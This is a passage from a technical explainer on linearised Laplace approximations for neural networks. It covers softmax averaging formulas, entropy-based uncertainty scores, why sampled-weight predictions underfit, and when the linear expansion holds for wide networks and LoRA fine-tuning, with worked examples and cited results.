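With two classes the formula simplifies to α₁/α₂ = (S₂₂/S₁₁) × exp(m₁ − m₂). If the two variances are equal they cancel, and the mean of the Dirichlet is the trained network's own softmax, however uncertain the logits are. In the running example the result is 0.787, which is close to the correct answer of 0.789 only by coincidence. Swapping the two variances changes the result to 0.937, although the variance of the gap is still 3.25 and the correct answer is the same.

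Hobbhahn and colleagues noted that the bridge is overconfident when variances are large, because it exponentiates the means but only divides by the variances. To correct this, they shrink the means and the covariance before applying the bridge. They say that experiments motivated this rescaling and that they have no derivation from first principles. It made predictions underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with an average confidence of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.433, compared with 0.87 and 0.083 for the probit approximation. Mucsányi and colleagues later obtained an ECE of 0.593 with the rescaled bridge on the same dataset, compared with about 0.01 for both sampling and a mean-field formula.

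### When averaging changes the predicted class

With two classes, the exact average never changes the predicted class. The sigmoid is symmetric around one half and the Gaussian is symmetric around its mean, so the average is above one half exactly when the mean gap is positive.

With three or more classes, averaging the softmax over the logit distribution can change the predicted class. Suppose the mean logits are 0.5, 0 and 0, and only the second is uncertain, with variance 16. The trained network gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27, but averaging gives 0.37, 0.41 and 0.22, so the second class becomes the most probable. It takes almost all the probability when its logit is high, whereas the first and third classes split most of it when that logit is low.

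A variance this large may reflect a wide prior more than uncertainty about the class. Averaging can therefore raise or lower accuracy, so accuracy is worth checking afterwards.

### Why sampling beat the formulas in Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of averaging for Llama2-7B on six question-answering tasks: sampling with the full S, sampling with only its diagonal, the separately scaled probit formula, and the Laplace bridge. Sampling with the full S consistently had the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL. The bridge was often the worst, and the other two were sometimes worse than full sampling. According to their analysis, the three alternatives probably do worse because they ignore the covariances between logits.

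The example supports this. A negative covariance widens the distribution of the gap between the two logits, so leaving it out gives a probability of 0.811 instead of 0.790. A positive covariance narrows that distribution, so in the earlier variant where the two logits rise and fall together, leaving it out of the probit formula gives 0.795 instead of 0.845. On two-option tasks such as Winogrande, a formula that scales or weights each logit by its own variance can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which exact averaging cannot do.

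In other experiments, Daxberger and colleagues concluded that the probit approximation offered the best balance of quality and computation for last-layer Laplace on images, and they made it their library's default. Sampling was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These results are compatible with the LoRA results if covariances between logits matter less in the last-layer setting. Each class has its own last-layer weights, which the prior makes independent of the other classes' weights, so S is diagonal wherever the data provide little information. Most LoRA weights are in earlier layers, where changing one weight moves all the answer logits.

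A better approximation to the integral does not guarantee better calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Lu and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.5 percent for mf0, the crudest variant, and 2.2 percent for the other two, although all three had the same NLL. The Gaussian over the logits is itself an approximation, and an error in the averaging can offset an error in the Gaussian. Lu and colleagues also tuned two extra scaling factors on held-out data, which can partly compensate for each variant's errors. With few classes, sampling with the full S is still safer, because any remaining miscalibration then comes from the Gaussian and not from the averaging.

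### Replacing softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues propose changing the network's output so that the average is easier to compute. One way to simplify the integral is to average the numerator and the denominator separately. With softmax, this gives exp(m_c + S_cc/2) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. This approximation works badly. It gives 0.915 in the running example, which is more confident than the trained network, and if all the variances are equal it gives the same probabilities as the trained network.

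Their alternative applies the sigmoid to each logit and then divides by the sum:

p_c = σ(f_c) / (σ(f_1) + … + σ(f_C))

The probit approximation estimates the average of each class's sigmoid, and dividing each average by their sum gives the class probabilities. With Φ in place of the sigmoid, the individual averages are exact. The division is still an approximation, but its error vanishes if the sum before averaging does not vary. The bound on the total error has one part that comes from the probit formula and does not grow with the number of classes, and another that shrinks as the variance of that sum falls. The method needs only the diagonal of S, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

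On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the sigmoid formula with last-layer Laplace had an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 samples from the same model. For the Φ version, the formula and sampling had similar ECEs of about 0.011 and 0.012. With a vision transformer, the NLL was 0.795 for the sigmoid and 0.820 for softmax with Laplace.

Some of that improvement comes from the training loss, not from averaging. The new output lets the network train on a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which improved the networks even before a Gaussian was used. The network must be trained for the new output, for 50 epochs in the ImageNet experiments, so the proposal loses linearised Laplace's main advantage, that it works on an already trained network. The proposal also ignores correlations between classes, a limitation its paper acknowledges, so it may suit LoRA models less well than last-layer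 Laplace.

### One temperature or one per input

The probit formula divides the gap by a temperature, as temperature scaling does, but here the temperature depends on the variance of the gap at x:

T(x) = √(1 + πv(x)/8)

If two inputs both have a logit gap of 2 but have variances of 0.2 and 3.25, the probit formula gives them temperatures of 1.04 and 1.51 and probabilities of 0.873 and 0.790. Temperature scaling would give both inputs the same probability, because with a single temperature the probability depends only on the gap. If v were the same for every input, the probit formula would reduce to temperature scaling. For two-class problems, the formula can therefore improve on temperature scaling only if v(x) is larger where the network is more often wrong. A later section compares the two methods on fine-tuned language models.

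For two classes, averaging never raises confidence, because T(x) is never below 1. It therefore cannot correct an underconfident network, but a single fitted temperature below 1 can.

With more than two classes, S(x) can do more than vary the temperature from input to input. It can bring the probabilities of two classes closer together while leaving a third much lower. Unlike a single temperature, it can also change the order of the classes, as in the three-class example.

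### Entropy and mutual information

Some uses need a single score for how uncertain a prediction is, for example to decide which questions to pass to a person. One option is the entropy of the averaged probabilities p̄, known as predictive entropy:

H(p̄) = −(p̄_1 log p̄_1 + … + p̄_C log p̄_C)

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. For two classes the maximum is 0.693 with natural logarithms. The running example has a predictive entropy of 0.516, up from 0.365 for the trained network alone.

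Predictive entropy mixes data uncertainty with model uncertainty. To separate them, compute the entropy of the softmax probabilities for each draw of the logits and average these entropies. This expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the logits were known, so it represents data uncertainty. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the label and the logits:

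mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(softmax(f))

In the example, the expected entropy is 0.364 and the mutual information is 0.152. An input whose logit gap is 1.32 with no variance has the same probability, 0.789, and the same predictive entropy, 0.516, but its mutual information is zero. Someone choosing which inputs to label would prefer the example input, because its label would give information about the weights.

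The draws that give the class probabilities also give predictive entropy and mutual information, but using few draws makes the mutual information too low, by about a tenth on average with 10 draws. A Dirichlet gives expected entropy and mutual information in closed form, which is the main reason to use one. The choice of score may matter little in practice. When Mucsányi and colleagues used their sigmoid model to tell mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones, mutual information ranked a random corrupted photograph above a random clean one 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for predictive entropy.

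## Why predict with the linearised network instead of sampling weights?

The Gaussian over the weights also allows a more direct way to predict, called the sampled predictive. This method draws many full sets of weights from the Gaussian, runs the network with each set, and averages the softmax probabilities. It needs no Jacobian. It often predicts far worse than the linearised network, sometimes worse than guessing, even though it looks more faithful because it runs the real network instead of a linear approximation.

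In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches on a small regression network with 50 hidden units, trained on a noisy sine wave with data in only two separate clusters. When they sampled weights, the fit was so poor that the error bars filled the whole plot. When they linearised the network, the error bars were narrow near the data and wider in the gap between the clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that draws samples from the true posterior, gave the same pattern.

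A harder test used real datasets, sorting the examples by each input variable in turn and holding out the middle third, so that a good method had to be uncertain there. On two of the datasets, the trained network alone had a test log-likelihood dozens or hundreds of units worse than linearised Laplace's. Mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, did about as badly. For predictions to fit the data and still vary in the gap, the weights have to change together, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. Only linearised Laplace did well on ordinary test sets without failing badly on the held-out middle thirds. All these Laplace results are for tanh networks, because ReLU activations caused problems for the linear expansion.

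Foong and colleagues were surprised that predicting with the linearised network worked better than sampling weights, since linearising adds an approximation. They suggested only that linearising seemed to compensate for a poor Gaussian approximation to the weight posterior.

### The consistency argument

Immer and colleagues proposed an explanation two years later. The GGN is the exact curvature of the linearised network's loss at θ*, so a Gaussian built from it approximates the posterior of the linearised network, which has the same prior and softmax as the original network but is a different model. A Bayesian prediction averages a model's outputs over that model's own posterior, but sampling runs weights from the linearised network's approximate posterior through the original network.

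On this view, the GGN replaces the network with its linearisation, and the Gaussian is one way to approximate the linearised model's posterior. Immer and colleagues conclude that predictions from sampled weights underfit even the training data because the weights are drawn from that posterior but used in the original network, not because the posterior is approximated by a Gaussian.

### Fitting a step with two weights

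Their illustration has six training inputs, at −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6. The negative inputs have label 0 and the positive ones label 1. The network has a single logit, 5·tanh(wx + b), and the weights w and b each have a prior variance of 1. The logit always lies between −5 and 5, and it rises with x if w is positive and falls if w is negative.

A falling curve would get all six labels wrong, so the true posterior gives almost no probability to negative slopes. Immer and colleagues confirmed this with 100,000 HMC samples. But the Gaussian is symmetric around the trained slope. Solving the example gives trained weights of about w = 0.41 and b = 0, and the GGN gives w a standard deviation of 0.58, so about 24 percent of draws from the Gaussian have a negative slope.

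Suppose one draw is w = −0.2 and b = 0. At the training input x = 6, the full network then has a logit of −4.2 and gives the correct label a probability of 0.015. The linearised network's logit starts at the trained value of 4.93 and changes linearly with the weights. Because the tanh is almost flat at that input, the logit changes by only 0.83 per unit of w, so it falls to 4.42 and the correct label still has a probability of 0.988. At x = 3, where there are no data, the same draw gives label 1 a probability of 0.06 in the full network and 0.83 in the linearised one.

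With sampled weights, the predictions at x = 3 have two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, so their average is far too uncertain. The linearised predictions have a single peak near 1, as the HMC predictions do.

Immer and colleagues also tried two narrower Gaussians, one from the exact Hessian and one with an adjustment called damping. Both still included negative slopes, and sampling weights from either one led to underfitting. The linearised network used the widest of the three Gaussians, and its predictions were much closer to HMC's.

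### Tests on tables and images

For a more realistic comparison, Immer and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on eight small tabular classification datasets, with ten random splits of each. The linearised predictive had a lower test NLL than the sampled one on all eight. Its NLL was 0.25 on a digit-recognition dataset, compared with 0.88 for the sampled predictive, and 0.43 on a vehicle dataset, compared with 0.89. The linearised predictive did better at every prior precision they tried.

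They then moved to convolutional networks on images, with KFAC, the layer-by-layer approximation, for the curvature. The results for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, were:

| Prediction method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | ECE | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.61 | 0.066 | 91.4% | 0.26 | 0.017 |
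| Sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.11 | 0.095 | 84.4% | 0.94 | 0.411 |
| Sampled weights, damped Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.59 | 0.052 | 91.2% | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| Linearised network | 81.4% | 0.60 | 0.084 | 92.3% | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Gaussian process version | 81.0% | 0.56 | 0.017 | 91.4% | 0.25 | 0.007 |

On CIFAR-10, the sampled predictive was not much better than a uniform prediction over the ten classes, which has an NLL of 2.30. Its ECE was still close to the linearised version's, because unconfident predictions that are mostly wrong can be fairly well calibrated.

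Linearising the network gave slightly higher accuracy than the trained network on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also improved NLL and ECE on Fashion-MNIST. The Gaussian process version had the lowest ECE on both datasets.

These experiments tied λ to the weight decay used in training. A large enough λ, chosen after training, would shrink the Gaussian until every draw was close to θ* and the sampled predictive regained the trained network's accuracy. The drop to 21.7 percent therefore depends on how λ was set. Tuning λ after training might narrow the gap, but also leave much less uncertainty.

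### Damping

Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues had made sampling work in 2018 by damping the KFAC approximation. KFAC stores a layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, so each eigenvalue of the curvature is a product qw, with one factor from each matrix. The correct precision in that direction is qw + λ. Ritter and colleagues added √λ to each factor before multiplying, which gives

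(q + √λ)(w + √λ) = qw + √λ(q + w) + λ

The middle term is an artefact of damping, and it can only narrow the Gaussian. If λ = 1, q = 100 and w = 0, the data do not constrain the direction and its variance should be 1, but damping reduces it to 1/101. Immer and colleagues object that damping narrows the Gaussian by an uncontrolled amount, because the prior precision now multiplies the data's curvature as well as adding to it. They also show that damping does not save computation, because the eigenvectors of the two small matrices already give the exact inverse.

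Damped sampling had better NLL and ECE than the linearised network on CIFAR-10, but worse scores on Fashion-MNIST. A full network can therefore predict well with sampled weights if the Gaussian is narrow enough.

### Later comparisons

Most later tests also favour linearising. In *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, Saiapin and Batselier (2026) applied both methods to a linear regression on a very large number of features, rather than to a neural network. The model stores its regression weights as products of small matrices, so its output is linear in each matrix but not in all of them together, as with the product BA in LoRA. On four regression datasets, the linearised version consistently had the lower test NLL, which they attribute to the mismatch that Immer and colleagues described.

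Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found the same on 11 regression datasets, using the full weight covariance and 1,000 draws. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and fitted a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance to the weights of one type of layer in its last four blocks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy was 38 percent with 50 sampled sets of weights and 70 percent with the linearised network. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, the figures were 34 and 71 percent.

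The gap was much smaller for a vision transformer with a Gaussian over the attention weights of its last two blocks. On CIFAR-100, sampling had an NLL of 0.444 and linearising had 0.459, and their accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points. Linearising did better on the other four image datasets, with an NLL 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The two methods must agree if the sampled weights stay close enough to θ* for the linear expansion to hold, so a small gap can occur without either being wrong.

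Comparing sampled and linearised predictions under last-layer Laplace does not test the effect of linearisation, since the logits are already linear in the last-layer weights. Rodrigo Pereira David, in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports an NLL of 1.36 for sampled and 1.49 for linearised last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-100. That difference must come from other parts of the two procedures, such as how they average the softmax.

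In another regression study, the linearised predictive's intervals were still too narrow. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* restricts the Gaussian to the few weight directions with the highest curvature and adds directions until the intervals cover enough held-out data. With 1,000 training points from a noisy sum of two sine waves, the sampled predictive needed 43 directions to reach its target coverage, and by then its average prediction had drifted away from the trained network. The linearised predictive stayed centred on the trained network, but even with the maximum of 50 directions, its nominal 95 percent intervals covered about 75 percent of the held-out points with 100 training points and only 40 percent with 1,000.

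According to the study, the intervals are narrow because the variance in high-curvature directions shrinks as data accumulate. Using the average training loss instead of the sum stops the Gaussian narrowing as the dataset grows, and with that change both predictives reached their targets with four directions or fewer. However, the rescaled Gaussian is no longer the ordinary Bayesian posterior, because a thousand examples now count as much as one. The intervals are also narrow partly because the Gaussian is restricted to 50 directions, which removes the variance of 1/λ that the complete Gaussian has wherever the data are uninformative.

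### Different weights, same function

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In LoRA, for example, doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) argues that current approximate posteriors assign different densities to such equivalent weights, so uncertainty about the weights no longer corresponds to uncertainty about the function. The paper uses reparameterisation to study why linearised predictions underfit less than predictions from sampled weights.

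The toy network f = θ₁θ₂ shows the problem. Suppose it has ten training examples, all with label 1, and λ = 0.18. The loss has a minimum at (2, 2), where the logit is 4 and the probability of label 1 is 0.98. Any other pair with a product of 4, such as (1, 4), gives the same logit. These pairs form a curve, which runs in the direction (1, −1) at (2, 2).

The Jacobian at (2, 2) is also (2, 2), so moving the weights any distance along (1, −1) leaves the linearised logit at 4. The data therefore do not constrain that direction in the linearised model, and the Gaussian keeps the prior variance of 5.6 there. But the full network's logit is constant only along the curve. At (2 + t, 2 − t) it is 4 − t², so a draw of (4, 0), which is well within the Gaussian's range, gives a logit of 0.

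Averaged over the Gaussian, the full network gives the training examples a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.92 for the linearised network. The exact Hessian would help a little, because its curvature in the direction (1, −1) is 0.36 instead of 0.18, but the Gaussian would still follow the straight line rather than the curve.

The linearised prediction still depends partly on which weights represent the function. If training had stopped at (1, 4), the logit variance would be 5.3 instead of 5.0, because the prior is the same for both weights but the Jacobian there is (4, 1). The difference would be larger with less data.

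### Does consistency make predictions accurate?

The consistency argument shows that linearised predictions are coherent, meaning that the posterior and the predictions belong to the same model. It cannot show that the model is good. A model whose output did not depend on its input would also have a posterior and make coherent predictions, but those predictions would be useless.

The step-function example also suggests that the mismatch Immer and colleagues describe is only part of the explanation. The Gaussian in that example used the exact Hessian of the full network's loss, so running its samples through the full network did not create this mismatch, but the predictions still underfitted. The more general cause is that a Gaussian can put a lot of probability on weights that the true posterior excludes, where a nonlinear network can behave almost arbitrarily.

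Linearising also helps when the Gaussian is not exactly the Laplace approximation to the linearised network's posterior, as with KFAC, which discards the correlations between layers and approximates the rest. With KFAC, the linearised network was still 60 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original network with sampled weights.

A simpler reason for the linearised predictive's reliability is that its logits are always centred on the trained network's. Bad draws can widen the distribution but not move its centre, so they mostly harm confidence rather than accuracy. The sampled predictive's logits can be centred elsewhere. This also explains why linearising improves so much on sampling and so little on the trained network. On the eight tabular datasets, the linearised network had a lower NLL than the trained network on three and a slightly higher one on four. On the digits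 it was much worse.

### Keeping the full network

The mismatch can also be removed by keeping the full network and improving the distribution of the weights. *Riemannian* methods do this by following the curved shape of the loss. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) draws a direction and distance from the usual Gaussian, then follows a geodesic from θ*, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface. The surface is the loss plotted over the weights, and the path bends away from steep rises. In the θ₁θ₂ example, such a path would tend to follow the curve of equivalent weights.

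The method matched or outperformed other Laplace approximations without linearisation or a carefully tuned prior. The paper suggests that the standard Gaussian may fit the posterior poorly. The main drawback is that every sample requires solving a differential equation numerically, with repeated evaluations of the loss. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies the same kind of sampling to generative models. Roy and colleagues instead use a random walk on a curved surface and report that it improves the fit to the posterior.

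David's method needs less compute. It first moves away from θ* in small steps, correcting each one to keep the training loss low, and stores 40 weight settings along this path. Each draw picks one of them at random and adds Gaussian noise in 30 directions of high curvature, with a spread chosen on held-out data. The noise avoids the flat directions, where large steps can ruin the full network's predictions. On CIFAR-100 the method had an ECE of 0.013, compared with 0.096 for the trained network, 0.028 after temperature scaling and 0.041 for a linearised method of the same rank. Noise around θ* alone, without the path, gave most of that improvement. The method's NLL was only slightly better than that of temperature scaling, at 0.951 against 0.960, and on ImageNet temperature scaling was better on both measures. The comparison with the linearised method doesn't isolate the effect of linearising,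 because the two methods also differ in their priors and in the directions they use.

Li and colleagues linearise the network one layer at a time. Starting from the input, they compute a Gaussian over the outputs of each linear layer and replace only the next activation function with its tangent at the Gaussian's mean. One pass through the network then gives the distribution of the logits, without sampling and without a Jacobian of the whole network. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume a layer's weights are independent of its inputs, and in attention layers they treat only the values as uncertain, not the queries and keys.

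On Fashion-MNIST, this layer-wise method had an NLL of 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the fully linearised network. On BoolQ with GPT-2, it did worse, with 64 percent accuracy against 70 percent and an NLL of 0.68 against 0.65. Li and colleagues used held-out data to fit an extra scaling factor for their own method's variance, so some of its gains may come from that tuning.

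## When is the linear expansion accurate?

The linear expansion is accurate if the linearised network matches the original over the weights that Σ makes plausible. A poor expansion can still produce good predictions, as in the step-function example of the previous section, and an accurate one can give probabilities that differ from the exact Bayesian answer if a Gaussian fits the posterior poorly.

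How well the expansion matches the original network still matters, because users take S(x) to measure how much the network's logits would vary. If the expansion is poor, S(x) measures how much a different function would vary.

### What the expansion leaves out

For a single logit and a small change d in the weights, the next term of the Taylor expansion is quadratic:

f(x, θ* + d) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)d + ½dᵀKd

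Here K is the P by P matrix of second derivatives of the logit at θ*, which the GGN drops. Linearised Laplace omits the terms after J(x)d. Since d is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the quadratic term's contribution has a simple form.

Written out, dᵀKd is the sum of K_ij d_i d_j over all pairs of weights. The average of d_i d_j is Σ_ij, so the average of the whole sum is tr(KΣ), where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The linear term averages to zero. The mean logit therefore moves away from the trained network's logit by

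½ tr(KΣ)

For the variance, rotate the axes so that dᵀKd becomes a₁u₁² + … + a_P u_P², where the u's are independent standard normal variables and the a's are the eigenvalues of Σ^½KΣ^½. The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so ½dᵀKd has variance ½(a₁² + … + a_P²). Its covariance with J(x)d is zero, because the average of a product of three zero-mean Gaussian variables is zero. The expansion therefore leaves out a variance of

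½ tr((KΣ)²)

This formula gives the full correction for a quadratic function. For other functions, the cubic term of the Taylor expansion adds a contribution of the same order, which can be positive or negative, so the formula indicates only the approximate size of the error.

Both errors shrink quickly as the Gaussian narrows. Dividing every standard deviation by ten divides the linear part's spread by ten and the mean shift by a hundred.

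Small second-order terms can also add up over many weights. Suppose a million weights each have variance 0.01, and K, the matrix of the logit's second derivatives, is diagonal with every diagonal entry equal to 0.001. The second-order term then shifts the logit's mean by ½ × 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 5, but adds only 0.00005 to its variance. Nearly every draw of the weights would raise the logit by about 5, while the linearised logit would stay centred on the trained value. If the second derivatives had mixed signs, most of the shift would cancel. Such a shift may explain why the average sampled prediction drifted from the trained network in the sine-wave regression of *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*.

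### A worked example

At x = 1 and with no bias, the small network from the step-function example of Immer and colleagues is 5·tanh(w). Suppose the trained weight is w = 1. The logit is then 3.81, the slope is 5(1 − tanh²(1)) = 2.10, and the second derivative is −10·tanh(1)(1 − tanh²(1)) = −3.20. Moving the weight up by one standard deviation gives:

| Standard deviation of w | New weight | Linearised logit | Network's logit |
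|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.91 | 4.82 |

With a standard deviation of 1, about 29 percent of the linearised logits are above the network's upper limit of 5. Moving one standard deviation down takes the network's logit to 0 but the linearised logit only to 1.71.

When the weight's standard deviation is 0.1, the quadratic term shifts the logit's mean by ½ × (−3.20) × 0.01 = −0.016, which is small next to the linearised logit's standard deviation of 0.21. The linearised variance is 0.0441, close to the network's 0.0452. When the weight's standard deviation is 1, the linearised variance is 4.41 and the network's is 6.19. Adding the quadratic term gives 9.52, which is further off because the Taylor expansion is poor so far from w = 1. Averaging the sigmoid over the Gaussian then gives a probability of 0.92 for the linearised network and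 0.82 for the original, compared with 0.98 for the trained network without averaging.

The formulas with K assume a smooth network. ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its kink. Suppose a network is a single ReLU, max(0, w), trained to w = 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. K is zero, so both error formulas give zero. But the output has mean 0.45 and variance 0.38, while the linear expansion gives 0.1 and 1. Foong and colleagues had problems when they linearised ReLU networks, and kinks within the Gaussian's range are a plausible cause.

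### The last layer

As Daxberger and colleagues note, the expansion is exact if the Gaussian covers only the weights of the final linear layer. The logits are linear in those weights, so K is zero.

The linear expansion is exact only if nothing nonlinear comes between the last layer and the linearised output. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) states this condition for networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials, and suggests sampling the output instead if another activation function follows the last layer. Softmax does not violate the condition, because the method linearises the logits and averages the softmax afterwards. Passing the logits through a tanh, as in the example above, would violate it.

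### More data or a larger prior precision

For other layers, the most direct way to make the expansion accurate is to narrow the Gaussian. A larger λ narrows it in every direction, but more data narrow it only in directions that affect the training predictions, and only if those predictions are not already close to certain.

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of training examples, N, affects the curvature and logit variance of a network with 50 hidden units and tanh activations. The network separated two interleaved half-moons of points, with N between 5 and 500 and the full GGN. The average curvature grew in proportion to N. The average logit variance on test points approached a 1/N decline for every prior precision from 0.001 to 1, though the decline began at different values of N. In that regime, ten times as much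 data reduces the standard deviation of the logits by a factor of about three.

In larger image classifiers, Rosso and colleagues estimated uncertainty with other methods, such as dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks. Uncertainty usually followed a power law in N, but they could not predict the exponents, which varied with the architecture and the training procedure. In one setup, which combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, model uncertainty rose with more data.

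Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, on growing subsets of question-answering data and of Quora question pairs, and the uncertainty from Laplace-LoRA stayed flat instead of following a power law. They suggest that the fine-tuning sets were too small to matter compared with the pretraining data. Another possible explanation is that confident training examples add almost no curvature, so Σ stays close to the prior covariance however many there are. Under either explanation, more fine-tuning data cannot be relied on to make the expansion accurate for LoRA, which leaves λ as the main control.

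A narrow Gaussian makes sampled and linearised predictions similar. In a regression on the strength of concrete, *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* used a network with about a million weights and restricted the Gaussian to at most 50 high-curvature directions. The sampled and linearised prediction intervals covered similar shares of the held-out points. With the standard posterior, both covered too few points, so an accurate expansion did not give well-calibrated intervals.

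### Very wide networks

A body of theory shows that networks become nearly linear in their weights as their layers get wider. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) explains the mechanism with a network that has one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (v₁σ(w₁x) + … + v_mσ(w_m x)) / √m

Here σ is any smooth activation function and each v is a fixed number, such as 1 or −1. Each weight w_i appears in only one term, so K is diagonal, with entries of size about 1/√m. The gradient has m entries of about the same size, so its norm does not depend on m. If the weights move a fixed distance, the linear change in the output stays about the same as m grows, while the curvature's contribution falls as 1/√m. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the same factor of √m for any ball of fixed radius around the initial weights.

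*Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) extends the result to feedforward networks with almost any pattern of connections, provided the number of outputs stays bounded as the network widens. The result fails at any width if the output has a nonlinear activation, which is another reason to linearise the logits rather than the probabilities. The bound on the number of outputs fits a question with four options better than next-token prediction, where a model can have more outputs than units in a layer.

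The fixed distance is a more serious limitation for Laplace. If each of the m weights has standard deviation s, a typical draw lies at a distance of s√m from θ*. With s = 0.1, that is 10 for ten thousand weights and 100 for a million, so a wider network also gets a wider ball. In the one-layer network, the linear variance and the variance left out by the expansion are

JΣJᵀ = s² × average of (σ'(w_i x) x)²

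½ tr((KΣ)²) = ½s⁴ × average of (σ''(w_i x) x²)²

Making a network wider does not by itself make the linear expansion accurate over a Gaussian whose variance per weight stays fixed. Width helps if that variance shrinks as the network gets wider, or if the data constrain most of the directions in weight space that affect the output.

### Fine-tuning that moves the weights little

Fine-tuning may look like a favourable case, because it starts from a network that already performs well and often changes it only slightly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They checked whether each training step changes the output by about the amount the gradient predicts, and whether the gradients stay close to their values before training. If both hold, fine-tuning is approximately regression with a fixed kernel.

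Both often held when the task was to fill in a blank, for example choosing between "great" and "terrible" after a film review. They attribute this to the pretrained model already doing such a task reasonably well, so the errors that drive the updates are small, and the updates are too. In their theory, the errors vanish as the width of the pretrained network goes to infinity. A new classification layer with random weights gives no such guarantee, because its initial errors are large at any width. In their experiments, kernel regression performed well only with a meaningful prompt.

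Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that those experiments also include cases where fine-tuning was not linear. They propose enforcing linearity with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. For squared-error loss, they prove that this penalty puts an upper bound on the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. The bound is proportional to the pretrained model's initial error and inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty. They also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearised version. A strong penalty can hurt performance on the task because it prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones.

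*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites a proof that the linear approximation holds throughout fine-tuning for randomly initialised, infinitely wide networks with squared loss, and empirical support for the approximation in pretrained language models.

These findings concern whether training stays in the region where an expansion around the pretrained weights is accurate. Linearised Laplace instead expands around the fine-tuned weights, and its Gaussian is widest in the directions that the training data do not constrain. Gradient descent hardly moves the weights in those directions, so a nearly linear training path provides little evidence about the expansion's accuracy there.

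A more direct test is whether sampled and linearised predictions agree. In the results from Li and colleagues in the previous section, the expansion failed this test on GPT-2, where sampling was far less accurate than linearisation. It may have passed it on the vision transformer, where the two methods had similar scores.

### LoRA's missing product

LoRA has a source of nonlinearity that is there even if the rest of the network is linear, because the update to each weight matrix is the product BA. If the Gaussian changes B by δB and A by δA, the new product is

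(B + δB)(A + δA) = BA + δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

The linear expansion keeps the two middle terms and drops δB·δA.

In the earlier example of the toy network f = θ₁θ₂ with trained weights (2, 2), the linearised logit has mean 4 and variance 5.0. The Gaussian has variance 0.63 in the direction (1, 1) and 5.6 in the direction (1, −1). The network is exactly quadratic, so the two error formulas are exact. Linearisation omits a mean shift of ½(0.63 − 5.6) = −2.5 and a variance of ½(0.63² + 5.6²) = 15.6, so the full network's logit has mean 1.5 and variance about 21. Nearly all of the difference comes from the direction (1, −1).

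For a full LoRA layer, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, compare the sizes of the terms. Their calculation assumes that every entry of δA and δB is independent with variance 1/λ, which is roughly right if there are few examples and the prior dominates. LoRA code usually multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant. The variance of one entry of the update is then

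- from the kept terms, α²/(r²λ) times the sum of the squared entries in one column of A and one row of B;
- from the dropped term, α²/(rλ²).

Each of those two sums has r entries. Dividing one variance by the other shows that the dropped term is

1 / (λ × (mean square entry of A + mean square entry of B))

times as large as the kept ones. The approximation is good if 1/λ is much smaller than the typical squared size of the trained LoRA weights. As an illustration, suppose the entries of both matrices have a typical size of 0.03. The dropped variance is then 22 percent of the kept variance at λ = 2,500 and almost nine times as large at λ = 63. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found best values of λ across roughly that range, from 63 to 2,512, when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, at several ranks on two text-classification tasks. The dropped term could therefore be minor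 or dominant in practice, depending on the size of the trained weights.

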